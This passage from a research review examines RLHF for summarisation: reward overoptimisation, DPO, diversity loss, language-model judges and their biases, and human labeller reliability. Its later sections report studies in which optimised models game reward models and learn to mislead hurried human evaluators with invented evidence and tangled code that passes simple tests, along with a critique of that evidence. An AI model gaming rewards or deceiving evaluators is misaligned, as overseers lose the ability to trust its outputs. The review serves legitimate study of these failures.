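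All these curves measure how well smaller models imitate the judgement of one larger model from the same family. If the gold model overrates confident or long answers, the proxies learn to do so too, and the gold model scores the resulting text as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The labeller curves for summaries show that human ratings also rise and then fall, but they don't validate the fitted constants. Those constants are therefore not a sound basis for deciding how many nats are safe for a real reward model.

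### Direct preference methods

The same rise and fall can occur with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found it on TL;DR. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using three related methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured quality by the win rate against the reference summaries with GPT-4 as the judge, so these curves also lack human judgements.

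With a loose constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model started getting worse almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to this.

IPO held up better than DPO and SLiC, probably because of its loss function. All three methods widen the gap between the policy's log ratios for the preferred and the rejected summary. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training always widens it further. SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a set size, and IPO narrows it if it becomes too wide.

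The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, did about as well. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but they don't show which formula is right.

In a result relevant to choosing between metrics, Rafailov and colleagues found that a model's accuracy in ranking a fixed set of human preference pairs was a poor predictor of the quality of its summaries. A model trained with DPO implies a reward for every summary, so they could check how often that reward ranked the pairs correctly. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate of the same model's summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both.

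Length was only part of the problem. The researchers added a term to discourage long summaries, and the models still over-optimised.

### An entailment classifier as the reward

Optimisation can also go well, as in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). The reward was a classifier's log probability that the summary follows from the article (entailment). The training data was XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often contains facts missing from the rest, so models that imitate it learn to invent facts.

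Three raters judged each system's summaries of 100 articles by answering four yes-or-no questions, including whether the article fully supported the summary and whether the summary covered the main points.

| System | Classifier: entailed | People: supported | People: covers main points | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 45.3 |
| Supervised, on entailed references only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 43.8 |
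| Reinforcement learning, stronger KL penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 44.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker KL penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 41.8 |
| Human-written reference | | 23.6% | 62.6% | |

The classifier gave far higher scores than the raters, who were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. But both measures rose, by 31 and 29 points, from the first system to the one with the weaker penalty. The improvement was real, although ROUGE did not show it.

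The classifier's approvals also seem to have become more reliable. If the 100 articles are typical, people accepted at most 43% of the supervised summaries that the classifier approved, and at least 54% of those it approved after training with the weaker penalty. Supported summaries had become more common, so an approval was more likely to be right. The opposite happened in detoxification, where strong treatment left mostly false alarms among the high scores.

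A summariser can avoid errors by writing less or by copying. The average summary did shrink from 21.7 to 17.7 words, and the share of its words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%. But the model had not simply become vaguer, since people also found that the shorter summaries covered the main points more often.

The raters compared only two penalty strengths, and the weaker one was better on both questions. An even weaker penalty might still have reduced quality, so these results don't show how far a metric can be safely optimised. They may also depend on the model having started out poor. On TL;DR, Roit and colleagues found that 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries already passed the classifier, and training raised this to 99.4%. With so little left to gain, further optimisation would mostly reward summaries that the classifier wrongly passes.

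### Less varied summaries

Optimisation can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. A labeller can't tell from a single comparison whether the model would write almost the same summary on every attempt. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF made a summariser's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning did.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares several outputs for the same input at each stage of training. One of its measures is EAD, a version of distinct-n that adjusts for length. Higher values mean more varied wording.

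| Stage | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| After DPO | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Final model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Output variety fell steadily on TL;DR, while on XSum it fell most sharply at the DPO stage. On CNN/Daily Mail, supervised fine-tuning caused the whole loss and DPO reversed part of it. A second line of models, trained to reason before answering, ended at 1.03 on TL;DR, above the base model. Preference training therefore doesn't always reduce variety, and sometimes the loss comes from an earlier stage.

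The loss of diversity is also partly avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) changes the training to encourage novelty. On TL;DR, this raised average diversity over ordinary PPO by 18% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for a 3-billion-parameter model. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also finds that RLHF usually reduces diversity, but it uses general chat questions, where diversity matters more.

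Low variety among summaries of the same post isn't obviously a fault, because a post has only so many important facts and a reader usually needs one summary. Repetition across different posts, as in the samples that end in "pls halp", is more serious because it means the wording no longer depends on the source. EAD for a single input doesn't measure repetition across posts.

### Sentiment and toxicity classifiers

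Researchers could draw the same curve for a sentiment classifier by saving policies at several KL divergences and having people rate the text for tone, fluency and relevance. Ziegler and colleagues provide only two rough points: the text probably improved at a KL target of 10 nats, and it became gibberish without a KL penalty. Quality must have peaked before the gibberish, but the two points don't show where.

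For toxicity, the closest human evidence is Welbl and colleagues' comparison of weaker and stronger detoxification, which didn't use reinforcement learning. Toxicity ratings generally improved with stronger treatment, and only separate tests showed that the models had become worse at handling minority topics and dialects. Raters who are asked only about toxicity might therefore never record a decline, because a policy can keep improving on toxicity by writing bland or irrelevant text.

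Human raters would need to judge fluency and variety too, because automatic measures of both got worse when Lu and colleagues trained Quark on only its highest-scoring samples. The test would also need prompts about the groups and dialects that classifiers tend to misjudge.

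## Language models as judges, checked against people

A language-model judge reads a source text and two summaries and picks the better one. Such judges now make most of the comparisons on TL;DR, including those used to plot the overoptimisation curves for DPO. In the best-known check, GPT-4 agreed with people on single pairs about as often as people agreed with each other. Its win rates still differed from human win rates by up to 16 points, because most of its disagreements with people favoured one system over the other.

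### From a prompt to a win rate

Rafailov and colleagues established the method that later work followed in 2023. They gave GPT-4 a Reddit post and two summaries, labelled A and B, and asked which one better summarised the most important points. GPT-4 had to write one sentence comparing the summaries and then the letter of its choice, and the researchers calculated the win rate from those letters. They randomised the order of the summaries each time so that a bias towards A would not favour one system.

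In one example, a 17-year-old wants to make up for years of ingratitude towards their parents. The question of what the writer can do for them appears three times in PPO's summary, in slightly different words, and once in DPO's. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary and called PPO's "repetitive and less clear".

The main win rates against the posters' own summaries, about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, were measured at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. Higher temperatures make word choice more random. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained base model, while DPO's changed much less.

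### What the volunteers preferred

Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the summaries, comparing each of three systems with PPO at temperature 0. The 24 volunteers in the final analysis were students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, mostly in computer science, and each judged 25 pairs. GPT-4 judged using two prompts, a simple one that mentioned only the important points and a concise one that also specified a summary without irrelevant details.

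| | DPO (temperature 0.25) | Supervised model (temperature 0.25) | PPO (temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, simple prompt and people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, concise prompt and people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |
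| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |

GPT-4 and the volunteers ranked the three systems in the same order, but GPT-4 gave each a lower win rate against PPO at temperature 0 than the volunteers did. With the simple prompt, DPO won 47% of GPT-4's 272 judgements, which is too close to half to show that DPO was worse than PPO. DPO won 58% of the volunteers' judgements, a little over two standard errors above half after allowing for two people having read most of the pairs.

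The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the volunteers'. This was sensible, but they used the same study both to select the prompt and as evidence that it works. The volunteers also compared models' summaries only with each other, so they did not test whether GPT-4 is fair to summaries written by people, which the main results used as the comparison.

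The researchers also applied the DPO and PPO policies to CNN/Daily Mail articles, replacing "forum post" with "news article" in the prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of 36% against the reference summaries and PPO had 26%. DPO's lead may well be real, but the estimate of how far either policy trails the references depends on GPT-4's judgments of news summaries. Nobody had checked those judgments against people's, since the volunteers read no news summaries.

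### How a judge can agree with people and still be biased

The supervised model's results show how 77% agreement can occur alongside a 16-point error. If the published percentages all cover the same pairs, they determine how often each combination of choices occurred. The table gives these frequencies per 100 pairs for the simple prompt.

| | GPT-4 picked the supervised model | GPT-4 picked PPO | Total |
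|---|---|---|---|
| People picked the supervised model | 23.5 | 19.5 | 43 |
| People picked PPO | 3.5 | 53.5 | 57 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed on 23% of pairs. GPT-4 sided with PPO in 19.5% of pairs and the volunteers did in the other 3.5%, so GPT-4 overestimated PPO's win rate by 19.5 − 3.5 = 16 points. If the disagreements had split evenly, agreement would still have been 77%, but GPT-4 and the volunteers would have given PPO the same win rate. A judge with 77% agreement can therefore be wrong about a win rate by anything from 0 to 23 points. Judging more posts doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from bias rather than chance.

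In the DPO comparison, switching to the concise prompt lowered the judge's agreement with human raters from 70% to 67%, but it also cut the gap between the judge's win rate and the human win rate from 11 percentage points to 4. Choosing the prompt with the higher agreement would therefore have given a less accurate win rate.

Agreement can also be high because a comparison is easy. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 in 83% of cases, so a judge that always picked temperature 0 would have agreed with them 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them only slightly more often, in 85% to 86% of cases.

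### Position, length and the judge's own style

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured position bias on TL;DR. They showed each pair of summaries twice to three versions of Google's PaLM 2, reversing the order the second time. The largest version picked the same position both times, and so a different summary, in 18% of pairs, the middle version in 21% and the smallest in 56%. The largest version usually favoured the summary shown first, whereas the other two favoured the second, so no single correction would work for all three.

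Random order stops position bias from favouring either system, but the bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. If a system would win 70% of pairs without position bias, and the judge chooses by position alone in 18% of pairs, the measured win rate will be 0.82 × 70 + 0.18 × 50, or about 66%. If the judge chooses by position in 56% of pairs, the measured rate will be about 59%. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders at least shows which verdicts depend on position.

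The best evidence on length bias comes from the DPO study. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the concise prompt because GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given the simple one. People often prefer longer summaries too, so GPT-4 is in error only to the extent that its preference for length exceeds theirs. With the concise prompt, the supervised model's win rate against PPO rose only from 27% to 32%, still well short of the 43% it received from the volunteers. Either the prompt did not fully remove the excess preference for length, or GPT-4 had some other bias towards PPO.

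A model acting as a judge may also give its own writing higher scores. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had the five models whose summaries they tested also rate summaries, on the same 1-to-5 scale as the crowd workers. The main results exclude the scores that models gave their own summaries. Human summaries were 0.02 points ahead of GPT-5.4's on coherence when those scores were excluded, but 0.13 points behind when they were included.

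Each model supplies only one of five scores, so a shift of 0.15 in the average means that GPT-5.4 rated the coherence of its own summaries about 0.75 points higher than the other judges did. The paper emphasises coherence and conciseness, where these higher self-ratings changed who scored higher. But by the same calculation, the effect is larger for faithfulness, at about 0.7 points on average across the five models, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the other qualities. Claude rated the faithfulness of its own summaries about 1.15 points above the other judges' average. Human summaries kept their lead on faithfulness only because it was wide. Some of the effect could be general leniency rather than self-preference, since a judge that gives everyone high scores will also give itself high scores.

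### Using the judge as the labeller

Lee and colleagues mainly asked whether a language model could replace the people who label the training data. They had PaLM 2 choose between the same pairs of summaries that people had compared for Stiennon and colleagues. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on PaLM 2's, then optimised a policy against each. For each post, three people ranked the resulting summaries.

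| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against supervised model | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against supervised model | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |

This is strong evidence that a judge's labels can be good enough for training, because people made the final comparison. Length accounts for more than half of both policies' lead over the supervised model, since their summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters and the supervised model's averaged 132. But length doesn't explain why the two policies tied, because their summaries were almost equally long. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human one.

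With the best prompt, PaLM 2's labels matched the human labels 78% of the time, which the paper compares with 73% to 77% agreement between people. This comparison probably favours the model, because the researchers tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, and those pairs are likely to be easier.

Even labels that agreed less closely with people were useful for training. The smallest PaLM 2, which had the severe position bias, agreed with people on only 63% of pairs, but a policy trained on its labels beat the supervised model 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length. The researchers had asked for each label in both orders and averaged the answers, which cancels much of the position bias. Other errors also tend to average out over thousands of training pairs, unless they consistently favour one kind of summary, in which case the policy can learn the same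 preference.

One possible fault in the AI-feedback policy's summaries is that several ended with the question "How do I get over this?", which the posts did not ask. The human-feedback policy also had faults, such as stating that a writer was 20 when the post gave no age. When people blindly ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, their rankings showed no significant difference between the two policies.

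Lee and colleagues found another case in which the more accurate reward model produced the policy people liked less. A reward model trained on labels from a basic prompt matched 77.9% of held-out human choices. One trained on labels from a more detailed prompt, which asked PaLM 2 to explain its reasoning first, matched 74.2%. Yet people preferred the policy trained with the second reward model in 59% of comparisons, or 55% at equal length.

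### When automatic judges disagree with each other

When researchers have no human ratings, they sometimes report two automatic judges side by side. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested XRLHF, a method for improving a policy after ordinary training, on policies trained with PPO and with ReMax, an alternative algorithm. One judge was GPT-4, with a prompt almost identical to the concise one from the DPO paper. The other was a public reward model built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. The table shows win rates against the supervised model on TL;DR.

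| Method | Pythia-2.8B, DeBERTa | Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B, DeBERTa | Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.8% | 70.4% | 63.6% | 68.4% |
| ReMax | 62.7% | 71.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% |
| PPO with XRLHF | 76.8% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| ReMax with XRLHF | 75.6% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 78.1% |

DeBERTa ranks PPO above ReMax on Pythia and below it on Llama, and GPT-4 does the reverse. But GPT-4's win rates for the two methods differ by only 0.8 and 0.5 points. If each win rate came from a separate random sample of posts, a gap of 0.8 points would need about 26,000 posts per method to reach two standard errors. DeBERTa's gaps of 3.1 and 6 points would need about 1,900 and 500.

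The published tables have no error margins. The GPT-4 results are best read as showing no difference between PPO and ReMax on either model, while the DeBERTa results may show one on Llama. Even a reliable gap between these particular policies might disappear if the researchers retrained both, because training runs vary too. The table is therefore poor evidence that either algorithm is better.

XRLHF's gains are larger, but DeBERTa was not a neutral measure of them because the method was partly built to raise DeBERTa's scores. The researchers had used the same DeBERTa model to score responses to 500 posts and identify the unsatisfactory ones. XRLHF then reduced the influence of the training examples that had led to those responses. A person read 50 responses to help set the threshold, but DeBERTa's scores determined which responses fell below it.

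GPT-4 had no such role, and it also found improvements in all four cases. Its gains averaged 8.1 points, compared with 10.8 for DeBERTa. This supports the method, but the paper relies on the DPO study for evidence that GPT-4 is a reliable judge. In that study, a couple of dozen volunteers compared different policies, so it can't rule out that GPT-4 is biased towards whatever XRLHF changes.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) found a similar disagreement in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Their algorithm, KLQ, and PPO achieved about the same reward-model scores on TL;DR at similar KL divergences, but GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's summaries at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. The two results are compatible because both algorithms were trained against that reward model and could have learned to score well on it in different ways. The researchers suggest that KLQ may generalise better.

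But the evidence for a preference is weak. At each setting, the judge compared summaries of only 32 posts, seeing each pair once in each order. The two verdicts on a pair are not independent, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% could be close to 9 percentage points. Brown and colleagues also plotted 80% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. KLQ led at every setting, which is more persuasive than any single result, but all the settings used the same 32 posts.

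### Newer judges

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026) contains the most detailed recent check of language models as judges of summaries. Each judge ranked six summaries of the same source, one written by a person and five by models. The table shows how often each judge's choice between two summaries matched the majority choice of three crowd workers.

| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
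|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 78.3% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 73.4% | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 77.5% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.2% | 76.8% | 71.5% | 72.2% |

These figures are higher than GPT-4's 67% to 70% in the DPO comparison, but they don't show how much model judges have improved. The majority vote of three people is a more stable target than one volunteer's judgment, and the crowd workers had passed a test of agreement with experts. The paper also gives no equivalent figure for agreement between two people.

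Overall win rates were close too. The judges ranked the human summary above each model's in 70% to 95% of cases, and the crowd did so in 66% to 90%. The paper suggests that judges apply the criteria more uniformly, but averaging alone may explain the difference. The crowd's figure counts each worker's ranking separately, while the judges' figure uses the average of four rankings. If each ranking independently put the better summary ahead 75% of the time, a majority of three would do so 84% of the time.

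A comparison with human agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) tested a judge that scores how well summaries of videos cover their content. The judge's scores correlated at 0.71 with the average of three annotators' scores, while pairs of annotators correlated at 0.72 to 0.78. The paper calls the judge comparable to the lower end of human agreement, but an average is less noisy than one person's scores. A fourth annotator as reliable as the other three should correlate with the average at about 0.83, so the judge was noticeably worse than a person.

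Smaller open models can be much weaker judges. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Llama 3.1's verdicts had an average balanced accuracy of 59.1% against human labels (guessing would give 50%). Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs raised this to 61.4%. Repeating runs this way removes some of the randomness in a judge's answers, but not its consistent errors.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with the expert ratings in SummEval, a collection of older news summaries. Agreement with the experts was moderate on coherence, consistency and relevance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.64. On fluency, alpha was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. SummEval's crowd workers also had a negative alpha with the experts on fluency (−0.39).

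Alpha can be negative because a judge is stricter than the experts, not because it ranks summaries backwards. If experts give almost every summary a 5 and a judge gives almost every one a 3, alpha will be strongly negative. The judges may have been stricter partly because they were instructed to look for formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on a few dozen features of each judge's internal activity to predict the experts' ratings. Alpha on fluency rose to 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, so the judges' internal activity contained information about fluency that was missing from their scores. But part of the gain may come from correcting the judges' strictness, since the classifiers had learned from 1,280 expert ratings. Uniform strictness would not affect a win rate, because it lowers both summaries' scores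 equally.

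## What the human raters themselves reward

Researchers usually accept a reward model or a language-model judge if its choices match people's, but human ratings also contain errors. In the clearest case on these tasks, labellers almost always preferred text copied from a Reddit post to the summary the poster had written. Later teams trained their labellers and got much better agreement. But raters still tend to miss factual errors in confident text, and they often disagree about what is toxic.

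### A policy that learned to copy

In the summarisation half of their 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on TL;DR posts and CNN/Daily Mail articles. Labellers picked the best of four summaries of each text, and each main policy used 60,000 of these choices. The team kept collecting choices during training so that labellers judged the policy's latest output, and they retrained the reward model 19 times.

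The RL-only policy started from plain GPT-2 and never trained on reference summaries, while the supervised-plus-RL policy started from a model that had already learned to imitate them. To compare two systems, the team showed three labellers a summary from each system for each of 1,024 texts and counted the majority's choice. The ROUGE figures below are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

| | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
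|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, RL-only policy | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| ROUGE, supervised-plus-RL policy | 12.5 | 31.6 |
| RL-only policy's win rate against supervised-plus-RL | 80% | 74% |
| RL-only policy's win rate against human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| RL-only policy's win rate against lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3's win rate against human-written references | 97% | 89% |
| Whole sentences copied, RL-only policy | 71% | 98% |
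| Whole sentences copied, supervised-plus-RL policy | 6% | 30% |

On both datasets, the supervised-plus-RL policy scored higher on ROUGE, but the labellers preferred the other policy. The ROUGE result is as expected, since only the supervised-plus-RL policy was trained on reference summaries. The labellers' preference is more surprising, because the policy they chose mostly copied sentences from the source.

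The RL-only policy copied selectively. On TL;DR, its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 also skipped these openings before fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned to reward anything beyond copying. Lead-3, which needs no training, still beat the policy.

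### Accuracy or a shortcut

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues read 30 summaries per system from each dataset and checked whether the source supported every statement. It did for 26 of the RL-only policy's TL;DR summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with 11 and 20 for the supervised-plus-RL policy, which often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The labellers' instructions listed adding information that was not in the source as a fault, but did not mention copying. A careful labeller could therefore reasonably prefer a dull, copied summary to a fluent but inaccurate one.

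The other explanation is that labellers used copying as a quick check. It takes seconds to see that a sentence appears in the post, whereas checking a paraphrase means understanding both texts. The researchers thought that accuracy alone could not explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They concluded that the labellers applied a different idea of quality from the one the policy was meant to learn.

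The later study by Stiennon and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. On news, their trained labellers also rated lead-3 above the references, but this was partly sound judgement because some of those references were poor. On TL;DR, however, the trained labellers rated simple copying baselines poorly, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred lead-3 to the references 97% of the time. This reversal is the best evidence that the earlier labellers were taking a shortcut on Reddit posts. It isn't conclusive, because the later team filtered the posts and had labellers grade these baselines from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between two summaries.

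Length may also have helped the copies. The 2019 team showed labellers only model summaries that ended between 55 and 75 tokens, and reported no adjustment for length. In one example, about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the RL-only summary has 50 words and the reference has 27.

Quality control was weak as well. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers, mixed in benchmark questions that several trusted labellers had answered the same way, and removed workers who did badly on them. The benchmark summaries came from the original model, so they became easier to recognise as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a poor worker, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's choices.

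### Agreement on four options and on two

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same option out of four, using outputs from the original model. An appendix gives these rates:

| Pair of people | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |

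The paper's main text instead says labellers agreed with the authors 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. One of the two versions must be wrong, but in both, labellers agreed with the authors much less often than the authors agreed with each other.

If the appendix is right, the TL;DR column is weak evidence of the shortcut. On summaries, labellers matched each other more often than they matched an author, which suggests they shared a standard that the authors did not hold. If they had shared the authors' standard but applied it carelessly, they would have matched an author more often than each other, as they did on sentiment. The gap on summaries is 8 points, which is only about 1.5 standard errors.

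The 77% agreement between labellers and researchers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues is less of an improvement on 38% or 46% than it looks, because those labellers chose between two summaries, where random choices would agree half the time.

Correcting for chance doesn't make the two scales comparable either. Suppose a post has two equally good summaries and two equally bad ones, and two raters always prefer a good summary to a bad one but choose at random between equals. They agree 50% of the time when picking the best of four, but 83% of the time when comparing a random pair, because four of the six possible pairs contain one good and one bad summary. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the same raters score 0.33 on the first task and 0.67 on the second.

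The 77% also leaves out comparisons in which either person expressed indifference. In the example, leaving out pairs of equals would raise agreement from 83% to 100%.

Comparing labellers with researchers within each study is safer. In 2019, labellers fell well short of the agreement researchers reached among themselves. In 2020, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the same kind of comparison, which is about as often as labellers agreed with them. The labelling had clearly improved, although the percentages don't show by how much.

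### How Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few labellers and wrote detailed instructions. New labellers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

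Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then recorded their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence. The team paid by the hour rather than by the comparison to reduce the incentive to take shortcuts. Each labeller answered some questions from a shared pool, discussed hard cases in a chat room and received feedback. The team dismissed the worst performers.

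Most batches included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the references, to detect drift in the labellers' standards. A change over time in the preference between the two would probably have meant that those standards had changed, but the preference stayed roughly constant. Drift had been a problem in 2019, when an early version of the labelling task used scores from 1 to 10 and labellers adjusted their scores as the policy's output changed.

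The copying also largely disappeared. In the 2020 study, 46% of the word pairs in the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's TL;DR summaries matched the post's wording, compared with 49% for the supervised model it started from. Better labelling may not be the main cause, because the 2019 policy that also began with supervised training copied few whole sentences too.

The labellers' good agreement with the researchers shows that they had learned the researchers' standard, but not that other readers share it. The team had selected labellers partly for this agreement. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree. The researchers advise against treating their own labels as the gold standard for a task on which people disagree more deeply than they do on summaries.

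### Which disagreements help a reward model

Across the whole training set, two labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons. On the comparisons with enough labels to test this, taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison because they preferred to have more comparisons. Removing labels that were uncertain or came from unreliable labellers generally made the reward model less accurate.

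Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same data to test which comparisons are most useful for training a reward model. In one comparison, 22 labellers preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man, while in another, two summaries of a post about a road trip received 11 votes each. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a deliberate mixture, and a random sample. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

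The mixture produced the most accurate reward model on held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set the least accurate. This makes sense, since a label from an 11–11 split is little better than random, while a model trained on unanimous pairs may learn to detect only obvious faults. The next table gives each model's rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with expert ratings in SummEval, the collection of news summaries.

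| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise the mixture's lead on coherence and relevance. But the mixture did much worse than the high-agreement set on factual consistency, so a developer who cares most about accuracy would not choose it. The random sample did fairly well on everything, which suggests that ordinary data collection supplies a useful range. The researchers trained policies on these rewards but evaluated their summaries only by ROUGE, so the study doesn't show which policy people would prefer.

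### Errors that confident writing hides

Agreement between raters also doesn't rule out mistakes that most of them make. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied which faults people notice in text from several language models. The three tasks were summarising news, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions.

Crowd workers marked each of 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and different workers gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source also lowered it, but by much less. Training a policy on such scores would therefore only weakly discourage false statements.

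Workers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an output written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a true statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression affected the other answers. Separate grades for accuracy and coverage, such as those labellers gave TL;DR summaries, may therefore be less independent than they look.

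In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowd's. The crowd missed many factual errors and misstatements of the source, especially in assertive text. In cautious text, the crowd reported more factual errors than in ordinary output, while the researchers found fewer.

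The researchers knew what they were testing and judged the errors themselves, so their labels are not neutral. The pattern is still plausible, and it matters for training because assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes text more assertive.

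Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested more directly whether optimisation makes errors harder to spot. Their two tasks were answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and writing computer programs, not sentiment control, detoxification or summarisation. In both tasks, they could check human verdicts against known answers. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

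Wen and colleagues found that after PPO, people approved more outputs, but correctness barely improved. Among questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the question-answering task, and from 47% to 70% with a general reward model. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests evaluators tried. When the models were trained on actual correctness instead, people accepted wrong outputs far less often.

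These results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published a critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question task, the reward models never received the passage, and the policy received an extract too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still earn reward for answers that sounded correct.

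Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two versions. The original study is still good evidence that optimised text can fool hurried raters, because its evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but it is weak evidence that normal RLHF has this effect. A labeller who can read a whole Reddit post in a minute is also in a better position to judge than an evaluator with 3 minutes for a long passage.

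### Who rates toxicity

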